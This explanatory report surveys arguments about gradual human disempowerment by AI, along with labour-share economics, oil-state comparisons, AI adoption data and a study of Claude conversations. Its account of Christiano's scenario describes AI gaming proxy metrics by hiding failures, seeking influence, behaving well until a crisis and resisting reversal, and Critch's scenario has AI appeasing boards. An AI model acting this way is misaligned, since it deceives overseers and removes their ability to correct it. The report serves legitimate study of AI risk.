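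Kulveit and colleagues think votes would lose influence too, although they should be the most durable source of it because nobody has to be economically useful to cast one. Ministers would rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. A parliamentary committee can question an official, but it might need more AI to review a decision made by AI. A government that could predict protests and needed little from its citizens would also lose less by reducing their rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government with states that live on oil revenue and are less responsive to their citizens.

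The argument about the state largely depends on the empirical claim that elections would lose their power over a government once voters had no other way to influence it. None of this shows that the claim is true.

### How the three reinforce one another

Institutions can correct each other, since governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the same connections can also do harm. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits for decades to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking.

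A remedy can also move the problem somewhere else. In the example, the obvious answer to falling wages is to tax the AI companies and pay every citizen an income. People can then afford bread, but they now depend for income on a government that used to depend on their money. If the government also regulates AI-written media to protect people from manipulation, it gains influence over what they hear about the government. The companies that supply nine-tenths of its revenue can buy newspapers, lobby for looser rules or threaten to move abroad. Looser rules lead to more automation, which leaves people with even less economic power.

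Citizens who owned shares in AI companies outright would be harder to pressure than citizens who received a monthly allowance, although a government could still confiscate the shares. The connections between the economy and politics can also work in people's favour. A public that is angry about lost jobs can elect a government that restricts automation, which protects the jobs and the unions that will campaign at the next election. Kulveit and colleagues have to show that the harmful loop is stronger than this protective one. Their main reason for thinking so is that companies, governments and individuals all gain in the short run from using more AI.

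### Could AI act on people's behalf?

If AI systems did what their users wanted, each person could have one that read proposed laws, monitored companies and negotiated on their behalf. 80,000 Hours lists a similar idea, that advanced AI might help people solve the problem, among the reasons to worry less. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend work on "AI delegates" that would represent people faithfully and keep up with the competition.

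Delegates would be most useful for informing people and helping them coordinate. In the example country, a delegate could warn a nurse in the fifth year that a planned tax reform would make her vote worth less in the thirtieth, and help her organise with a million others. By the thirtieth year it could still explain the law to her, but it could not make a strike hurt the government. The tax office would also have its own loyal AI. Because delegates would do little to restore lost bargaining power, they would have to become common while people still had some.

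Earlier accounts of gradual failure differ on whether the AI systems try to do what people want at all. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes what might happen if developers fail to build systems that try. In the first part of his scenario, people give AI systems numbers that stand in for what people care about, because machine learning is very good at finding ways to improve a number. A police force, for example, might use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. At first the way to do this is to prevent crime, but eventually it is easier to suppress complaints and hide failures.

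For a while, people notice such problems and choose better numbers. As the systems become more complex, correcting them also becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people hand that job to machines too. Christiano expects the public to demand reform, but he thinks the demands would be badly directed, and that a country that really slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong, because everyone would be getting richer.

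In the second part, training produces some AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Behaving well helps them gain influence, so they behave well until a war, natural disaster or cyberattack leaves people unable to recover from a widespread failure of automation. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said people could not reverse the changes by that stage because AI systems would be doing almost everything in the world, would not want a reversal, and could stop one.

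In the discussion below the post, Christiano said the first part was misleading on its own, because the slow period could be brief and an AI takeover, with robot armies, might follow soon after. Readers often take that part for a complete story in which people become irrelevant but nobody attacks them. Carl Shulman, another researcher, thought the halfway state would be unstable. People with fairly well aligned AI would use it to build better aligned AI and undo most of the damage, while people who could no longer undo the damage would soon lose almost everything. Christiano also thought it more likely than not that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. He therefore describes a slow loss of control that becomes abrupt, and his account depends on a technical failure. Kulveit and colleagues drop that condition because they think aligning individual AI systems with their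 designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent a loss of control.

### Competing companies and accumulating damage

Andrew Critch's account is closer to theirs, because it centres on competition. In Critch (2021), *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, software firms sell "management assistants" whose advice is so good that managers automate most of their own jobs. Companies that don't use them fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with each other, faster than any human can follow. They form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They sell people excellent goods at very low prices, which makes them hard to sue, because competition law is based on harm to consumers. The companies' own boards can no longer tell whether the machines are serving people or only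 appeasing them. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks adapt, regulators demand better reports, and countries with loose rules attract so much business that strict countries relax theirs. Every version ends the same way. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process" because it tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member. Similarly, fixing or closing a single company would not stop the production web. People would have to reduce the competitive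 pressure on all the companies.

One objection is that shareholders need to breathe, so a company whose AI obeys them would have no reason to use up the oxygen. A defender can answer that each board gives its AI more freedom than it would like, because regular consultation is slow and rival boards no longer require it. But keeping people alive would take only a small part of such a rich economy's output, so the scenario requires companies and governments to fail to agree even on a restraint that would burden each of them little and save everyone's life. They sometimes reach such agreements, as governments did when they phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Agreement is harder when cheating is profitable and hard to detect, as it might be in the production web.

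In a 2024 passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch estimated that if someone develops AGI, there is a 50 per cent chance that humanity will then gradually cede control to it in a way that leads to extinction. This figure does not include outcomes in which people lose power but survive.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different kind of gradual catastrophe. She contrasts "decisive" risks, in which one abrupt event ruins humanity, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until something triggers an irreversible collapse. People usually class these smaller harms as AI ethics problems. In her scenario, set in 2040, AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, hackers use networks of household devices to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated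 nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with. A shock that a healthy society would have absorbed then spreads from one weakened system to the next.

Kasirzadeh hopes to reconcile researchers who worry about extinction with those who worry about present harms, by arguing that enough present harms can add up to an existential catastrophe. Her account depends on a critical threshold, but she leaves it to other work to say how to locate it. Without that, nobody can tell whether a society is approaching collapse or going through a difficult decade.

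| Account | Main cause | Must AI pursue goals people did not intend? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions no longer need people | No | People cannot influence outcomes, and may die out |
| Christiano | AI pursues measurable goals, then influence | Yes | A slow loss of control, then probably a fast one |
| Critch | Competition between automated companies | To some extent, as companies' aims drift | Machines use up what people need to live |
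| Kasirzadeh | Many harms weaken society at once | No | A shock causes permanent collapse |

In the first three accounts, machines keep running a productive civilisation in which people have lost their influence. In Kasirzadeh's, civilisation breaks down, and machines may not be in control afterwards. Making society more resilient would help in her scenario, but it might do little about an automated state that runs smoothly.

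### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios leave out society's reaction. His August 2026 paper *Why do we need social singularity?* focuses on the accounts of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh. He says both describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as job losses causing protests that lead to new laws. He calls this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts to it.

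Jedlička describes several ways people could change the course of events. One is by acting on what they believe is happening. If customers think a bank is about to fail and withdraw their money, it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, if the public blames AI for a round of redundancies, the political effect may be the same even if bad management caused them.

People also organise against technology that threatens them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Some opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike, and others have tried to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data. Jedlička thinks workers threatened by AI may organise better than the machine-breakers did, because many are highly skilled professionals. He imagines a conflict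 between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their jobs or their independence to it.

Jedlička also doubts Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", because countries would not all follow the same path. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger social protection than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of both companies and public debate. Early choices can last a long time, as with the 1846 law that set the width of British railway tracks.

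Personal relationships with AI could make people either less or more likely to resist losing influence to it. Jedlička cites a 2026 study in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak but comforted them while their mothers were away. People who grow up with such machines might defend them. But psychologists have also found that people often fight to regain a freedom they feel is being taken away, and an AI system that constantly guides and monitors its users could provoke that reaction.

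His own term, "social singularity", means a sharp break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI, before the AI itself arrives. A widely believed prediction of AI takeover could lead people to prevent it. (Brown and Duguid made a similar point about successful warnings.)

Kulveit and colleagues had already answered more of this than Jedlička allows. *Gradual Disempowerment* discusses strikes, boycotts, regulation, elections and revolution as feedback that protects people, and argues that each would weaken as AI replaced the people behind it. It also addresses whether people would notice and coordinate, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion, that governments could use AI to stop unrest before it spread, and that countries that held back would lose power to those that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues recommend limits on AI ownership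 and mandatory human oversight, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps.

These answers work better for the end of the process than for the beginning. In the example, the government can ignore a strike in the thirtieth year but probably not in the fifth, when people still have every means of resistance they have now. The argument depends on people not using them in those early years. Kulveit and colleagues have one good reason to think they might not: the early years could be pleasant. In a simplified model they present, wages rise for some time and then collapse before automation is complete. People would then have the least to complain about while their bargaining power was greatest. But average wages can rise while many people lose their jobs, and those people may resist before the collapse. The real gap Jedlička has found is that the paper doesn't say how quickly people would react compared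 with how quickly they would lose their bargaining power.

One difficulty is noticing the loss of influence, because national output would keep rising and might look like success. Kulveit and colleagues propose other measures, such as AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. These measures could give people a reason to act before they felt any loss.

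History gives Jedlička's argument only limited support. The machine-breakers lost, and he concedes that revolts like theirs often had little lasting direct effect. Workers later won higher pay, safer factories and the vote from employers and governments that needed their labour. Those successes don't show whether people could resist once they were no longer needed, which is the situation Kulveit and colleagues are asking about. The precedents are still encouraging about the years before people reach that situation.

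Both sides are partly right about differences between countries. A country that restricts AI may become poorer and weaker than its neighbours, but many poor and weak countries still govern themselves. Disempowerment would become global only if the stronger countries conquered or coerced the others, or outbid them for essential resources. Kulveit and colleagues mention some of these pressures but do not show that they would reach every country.

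Jedlička does not claim that resistance would succeed, or specify when it would be strong enough to matter. He allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, and that past societies' luck with technology might not be repeated. If his critique is right, a smooth, unopposed slide into disempowerment is less likely, but some of the alternatives he describes are violent. In Kasirzadeh's account, a violent conflict over AI could be the shock that makes a weakened society collapse.

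## Economic models and the comparison with oil states

People's ability to resist losing influence to AI depends partly on how long the economy needs their work. The *labour share* is the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital. In several economic models, it falls towards zero once machines can do every task and their number keeps growing, although wages need not fall. Whether people who lost their economic importance would also lose political power is a separate question, and the closest evidence comes from countries that depend on oil income.

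### An economy with ten tasks

Suppose an economy makes a single good, and each unit takes one hour of work on each of ten tasks. People supply 100 hours of work a day. Machines supply 1,000 hours, but only on tasks that engineers have automated. If engineers have automated none, people divide their time among all ten tasks and make 10 units a day, so an hour of work earns a tenth of a unit. Once machines can do nine tasks, people spend all 100 hours on the tenth. Output rises to 100 units, and an hour of work earns a whole unit because human work is scarce relative to machine time. When engineers automate the last task, output rises to 110 units, but an hour of human work is now worth only as much as an hour of machine time, so the wage falls back to a tenth of a unit.

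| Tasks machines can do | Machine hours | Output | Hourly wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 8 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 9 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 110 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,010 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 10,010 | 0.1 | 0.1% |

The last step of automation cuts wages by 90 per cent because no employer will pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same job. After that, adding more machines does not change the wage, but labour's share of income keeps shrinking.

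In the ten-task example, workers unrealistically take all the income until engineers automate the last task, because the tasks cannot substitute for each other at all. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) allows some substitution, so the owners of machines earn something throughout. In one of its illustrations, an economy has ten times as much capital as labour. Wages rise until machines can do roughly 83 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent. By the time machines can do ten-elevenths of the tasks, people earn no more than the machines do, because too many workers are competing for the few tasks that remain.

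### What recent models conclude

In a growing economy, wages depend on what Korinek and Suh call a race between automation and capital accumulation. Automation pushes workers into fewer tasks, while additional machines make the remaining human work more valuable. They simulate four versions. If automation removes 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages rise nearly as fast, indefinitely. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise a little, then collapse before automation is complete, while output growth eventually reaches 18 per cent a year. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth version, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that only people can do. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, when there are enough machines to make human work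 scarce again. The 20-year and five-year periods come from Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate of when AGI might arrive, so the simulations are not evidence about the date.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models the long run after AGI arrives, assuming that a finite amount of computing power can replicate any kind of work and that total computing power grows without limit. He calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy or food. Other work, perhaps including the arts and hospitality, is *supplementary*. Machines eventually do all bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but their pay for it cannot exceed the cost of replacing them with computers. Since this cap stays fixed while output grows with computing power, labour's share of income approaches zero.

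To illustrate the scale, Restrepo puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, all existing computers together at about 10²¹, and their long-run potential at up to 10⁵⁴. At that potential, human work would be a negligible part of the total. But by the same figures, eight billion brains still have at least 80,000 times the capacity of today's computers. If total computing power doubled every two years, computers would take about 33 to 46 years to catch up. The labour share could fall a long way before then, but Restrepo's theorem covers only the long-run limit and gives no timing for the fall.

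Other models change the assumptions and reach different results. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) separates physical from cognitive work, because some things people find easy, such as walking over rough ground, are hard for machines. If nobody can ever automate physical work, or if computing power stops growing, the labour share settles above zero. If physical work can be automated but is expensive to automate, it keeps the share up for decades, though in the paper's example the share reaches zero by year 100. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the share settles at about 40 per cent if automation creates no new tasks for people, and at about 60 per cent if new tasks fully offset the automated ones.

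New tasks have kept people employed through earlier waves of automation, but Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs recombine elementary tasks that already existed. Writing prompts for an AI system, for example, consists of defining a goal, typing, reading the result and judging it. If machines can do every elementary task, they can also do any new job built from them. The fall in the labour share then follows almost directly from the definition of AGI, provided that computing power keeps growing. The main dispute is about whether AI will become that general and how much it will cost to run.

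### Falling wages and a falling share

Wages can rise even as the labour share, the part of output that goes to workers, falls. In the United States, the share fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the decline in the share accounted for about 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because output grew by more than enough to make up for workers' smaller share. They also estimate that a further fall would raise average wages in all twelve industrialised countries they examined.

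This result assumes competitive markets and a fall in the labour share caused by better technology or more capital. If companies instead took a larger share by using their market power, the researchers would expect wages to fall. The estimate also can't be extended to a labour share of zero, because for any fixed amount of capital per worker, a zero share means a zero wage. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that AI lowers the labour share if it can replace labour fairly easily, but lowers wages only if it can replace labour even more easily.

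Korinek and Suh's equations even allow wages to rise forever while the labour share disappears. With the values they use in their simulations, this happens if the proportion of tasks that only people can do shrinks by between 9 and 18 per cent a year. At 12 per cent, wages eventually grow by 12 per cent a year and output by 18. Twenty years of this would make wages about 11 times as high and output about 37 times, so the labour share would fall to less than a third of what it had been. (Their proposition says that the share converges to one in this case, but their own growth rates imply that it converges to zero.)

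Restrepo argues that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI. A group of workers could, in principle, set up a zone without AI and produce as they did before. In a competitive economy they would do this if it paid better than their current jobs, so their wages outside the zone must be at least as high. This protects workers as a group but not each worker. If technical breakthroughs rather than shortages of computing power set the pace of automation, wages in an occupation would fall suddenly when machines took over its last tasks.

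In Restrepo's model, workers are better off on average but unimportant to the economy. He writes that today's economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". This is what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment.

The labour share also differs from people's share of income, because the machines' owners receive income from them. In Korinek and Suh's main model, one representative household owns all the capital and does all the work, so it grows richer even when its wages collapse. Real households own very unequal amounts of capital. The models imply that people would lose their importance as workers, but their income as owners would depend on how a society distributes ownership of the machines.

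### Could some work stay human?

The usual economic reason to expect lasting work is *comparative advantage*. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still gains by employing him, because her own time is worth more in court. Even if AI were better at everything, people could likewise specialise in the work where its advantage is smallest. Restrepo accepts that people would still have useful work, but not that this would preserve labour's share of income. Unlike the lawyer's hours, computing power keeps growing. If machines did half of the essential work and people the other half, the machines' half would soon outgrow what the fixed human half could support. It would then be more profitable to use machines for both, so comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people a minimum level of earnings.

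Scarce inputs make the outlook for wages worse. The imaginary zone without AI would have to outbid data centres for land and energy. Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as minerals, to their slowest scenario and give it 10 per cent of income. In this version, wages peak after about 10 years, and people lose their advantage over machines after about 25. Restrepo replies that AGI could help expand the supply of land and energy. He also argues that wages and rents from scarce resources would together still rise, but people who own no land would receive only the wages.

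People may also prefer a human for certain jobs. Restrepo doubts that this preference would always hold if machines did the job much better. Few parents would deny a sick child a much better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. The preference is stronger where the person is part of what the customer is buying, as in a live concert. If people always spent a fifth of their income on services that only humans could provide, the labour share would stay near a fifth however many machines there were. These workers might still have little bargaining power, because a strike by musicians, for example, would not interrupt essential services such as electricity.

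Societies could also reserve work for people by law. Korinek and Suh call the jobs of priests, judges and lawmakers "nostalgic" if people keep them after machines could do them. Enough such jobs could keep wages growing. In one simulation, a government starts to restrict automation in year 14, and wages rise exponentially instead of collapsing. The country loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all the output it could have had. Keeping human judges would also be hard to defend if AI judges became demonstrably fairer.

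### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that if people lost their economic weight, they would also lose political power. Their 2025 essay series, *The Intelligence Curse*, starts from much the same idea as Kulveit and colleagues, that governments and companies invest in people because they need people's work and fear their votes or revolts. If AI did the work, this spending would no longer bring a return. In an earlier essay, Drago quotes Laine's summary that AI would reduce "the incentives for society to care about humans" while entrenching those who already have power.

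Some writers compare AI with oil. Both take a lot of capital to exploit, can be controlled by a few owners, and can fund a government without much help from its citizens. Political scientists call a country that relies on such income a *rentier state*. *Rent* here means income from controlling something scarce, beyond what it costs to supply. The *resource curse* is the tendency of some resource-rich countries to have worse governments, more conflict or poorer citizens than one would expect from their wealth.

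Drago and Laine propose monitoring government revenue for early signs of the curse. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine put oil's share of state revenue at about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies reached a similar share in other countries, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

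Drago and Laine think that demand for human service would not solve the problem. Most parents would prefer a human teacher, but that preference creates no jobs if parents have no income to pay for a school and the government gains nothing from educated workers. This argument is strong for governments that answer to nobody. In a democracy, parents can still vote for schools, so the argument depends on votes losing their influence. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about the state depends on the same assumption.

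### The evidence from oil states

Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviews research on whether oil wealth weakens democracy and concludes that it helps authoritarian governments survive. No country with high oil and gas income has successfully become democratic since 1960, and a statistical summary of 29 studies found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. There are few oil-rich democracies to study, and findings about them are mixed. Some studies find that oil makes them more stable, some find no effect, and others find that it contributes to breakdown under certain conditions, such as in poorer countries.

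A common explanation is that oil lets rulers keep taxes low and buy off opponents, so citizens have less reason to demand a say. Ross reports some support for this, although the correlations between countries are fragile. In a field experiment in one district of Indonesia, a "taxation" treatment led people to monitor officials more, but a "windfall" treatment did not. Surveys in 15 African countries linked resource income to weaker tax enforcement and less demand for democratic government. These findings fit Drago and Laine's account, but they also suggest that citizens contribute to the problem, because people who pay less tax may watch their government less closely.

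In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) challenged the claim that oil causes dictatorship. A country might depend on oil because it has a weak economy, and have a dictator for the same reason. So they compared countries with their own past, using data going back to 1800. They found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, they classed 45 as helped by them or unaffected.

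Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed the same data and found that Haber and Menaldo were right up to the 1970s but not afterwards. Oil was not economically important to any country before 1918, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept most of the profits from developing countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or negotiated better contracts. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers and five times the rate of larger producers. Andersen and Ross also object that Haber and Menaldo drew conclusions from resource-rich countries alone. Many of these became more democratic, but countries without oil did so faster.

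Norway is the standard counterexample to the resource curse. It has a stable democracy, and its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. But it had a working democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, so it is better evidence that good institutions can survive oil money than that a country can build them once it has oil money. Norway's institutions also have not had to survive in a country that no longer needs its citizens' work. If oil provides 30 per cent of government revenue, the other 70 per cent still has to come from elsewhere.

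Dictatorships with similar oil income can also treat people very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in extreme poverty. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman shows that people can gain a great deal in health and comfort without gaining the power to remove their ruler. But Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and autonomous drones to end the threat of revolt.

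### How far the comparison goes

The evidence from oil states suggests that AI revenue would help existing dictatorships last, but gives much less reason to think it would turn established democracies into dictatorships. It therefore supports a narrower claim than the intelligence curse.

The comparison also depends on who receives the money. Andersen and Ross found the curse only in the period after governments took control of oil income. Ross also cites research finding that, in five former Soviet countries, oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. AI profits go first to private companies, often in another country. A government that imported all its AI might lose taxes on wages without gaining any AI revenue. It would then be short of money, unlike an oil state that is rich enough not to depend on its citizens.

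AI may not produce oil-like profits. Nobody can copy an oil field, but competitors can build more data centres. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns while it is scarce and ordinary returns once there is enough of it. If several companies sold similar AI systems, competition could pass much of the gain to customers. Drago and Laine's comparison depends on a few companies or governments keeping control of AI or of something it needs, such as chips or energy.

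In other respects AI could be worse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy, and even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and clerks. Drago and Laine point out that AI would remove both limits. This is a reasonable argument for expecting AI to have a stronger effect than oil, but evidence from oil states cannot confirm it, because all of them have needed people.

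### Taxes and ownership as tests

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) calls for research into a tax on AI use as a possible remedy. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and companies often charge by the token. A *token tax* is a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale. At a rate of 10 per cent, the AI company would pay the government 10 cents when a customer buys $1 of tokens. The tax would apply only to use by final consumers, not to sales between businesses. Governments would collect it where people use the AI, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue.

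Taxes on wages could raise little once labour's share of income was small. Irwin and colleagues quote a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the maximum share of national income that such taxes can raise: (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α)). Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to taxation. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent when the labour share is 60 per cent, but less than 10 per cent when the labour share is 10 per cent.

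A token tax could fill that gap in the budget and fund an income for every citizen, but it would not make the government depend on its citizens again. If Drago and Laine are right, a government funded by token taxes would eventually stop sharing the money, as some oil states do. If such a government kept sharing the money for decades after citizens had lost their economic leverage, that would be strong evidence against their argument. Irwin and colleagues urge governments to pass such laws before they lose all incentive to do so. They therefore seem to accept much of Drago and Laine's argument about incentives.

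Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and distributing the income from it. If every citizen owned an equal part, labour's share of income could fall to zero while citizens still received all of it. They would also keep some economic leverage, because companies would need their money and perhaps their votes as shareholders. But a government that needed nothing from its citizens could still confiscate their shares.

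## Studies of what people hand over to AI and how well they check it

The economic models describe a world where machines can do all the work, but in August 2026 about one American employee in six used AI at work every day, and nearly half used it less than a few times a year, if at all. Use is growing quickly, and experiments suggest that people often check a machine's work poorly.

### How many people use AI at work

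The polling company Gallup regularly asks a random sample of US employees how often they use AI at work. The latest figures below come from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. The earlier ones come from Andy Kemp's Gallup reports, *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, and from Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026).

| Quarter | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
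|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| Third, 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| First, 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| Second, 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| Third, 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

Daily use of AI at work doubled in little more than a year. It was 44 per cent in technology, 29 per cent in finance, 24 per cent in professional services and between 8 and 17 per cent in other industries. According to Semafor, people mostly use AI at work for writing and editing or for research. Gallup found that 65 per cent of employees in organisations that had adopted AI thought it had made them more productive, but only 14 per cent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done.

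Surveys of businesses give lower figures. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reports that the share was about a quarter by December 2026. These figures count every firm equally, whatever its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) uses the same Census survey and finds that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

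*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares that 18 per cent with a survey of individuals, about 41 per cent of whom used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them may use a chatbot that their employer doesn't know about. The trend in the Census figures also has a break in November 2025, when the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether it used AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that used AI only for its accounts might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

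All these surveys measure use of AI, which is a poor guide to how much people delegate to it. A manager who asks a chatbot for a synonym every morning counts as a daily user, while a bank whose software refuses loans without human involvement counts as one firm that uses AI.

### Delegation and assistance

AI companies can see more of what people hand over, because they have the conversations. Anthropic sorts conversations with its assistant, Claude, into "automation", where the user hands over a task, and "augmentation", where the user and the AI work on it together. Its September 2025 *Anthropic Economic Index Report* found that the share of conversations in which users handed over a whole task with little further involvement had risen from 27 to 39 per cent in about eight months. Among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, 77 per cent of use was automation. The trend among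 consumers then reversed, and the January 2026 edition put automation at 45 per cent of consumer conversations and augmentation at 52 per cent.

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified about 49 per cent of messages to OpenAI's chatbot as "asking", which means seeking information or advice, and 40 per cent as "doing", which means requesting a finished output such as an email or a piece of code. Among messages about work, about 56 per cent were "doing".

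Neither company can see what people do with the AI's answers. People may rewrite every line of a complete letter they asked for, or ask only for advice and then follow it without questioning it.

Programmers have handed over more of their work to AI than most people have. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the company's figure was 25 per cent in October 2024 and that human developers review the code. In October 2026 Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, found that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. So AI can write most of the code while people remain involved in most of the changes. But "steering" might mean a day of careful direction or one line of instruction, so the 88 per cent figure doesn't measure how well anyone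 checked the result.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also found that AI research as a whole had not sped up significantly. The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). These statements are hard to reconcile fully, but AI could be doing much of the work without speeding up the whole process if people remain the slowest part of it.

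### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that people were giving up their own judgement. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince them that the forest is scrubland, or pressure them into ranking economic needs above a forest they care about. Or they might know what they think but, being short of time, let the AI write a public comment that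 misstates it. Losing a skill does not count unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on their values, so a sailor who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered.

A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A similar potential exists when a patient relies on a doctor, who could mislead them but usually doesn't.

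| Type of potential | What happens | What counts as severe | Moderate or severe conversations analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI may give the user false beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 7,200 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user asks the AI to judge right and wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 7,883 |
| Action distortion | The user delegates decisions that involve their values | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 13,172 |

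The sample was a random selection of consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on every type of potential. It also rated four conditions that might increase the risk: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis.

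Severe cases were rare. Reality distortion potential was severe in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at 100 million conversations a day, this rate would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily. Severe cases of the other two types were rarer but occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one user in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, if each conversation is counted as a separate user.

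About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with about 5 per cent for health and under 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. People therefore seem to hand over judgement most readily where nobody else is likely to review the decision.

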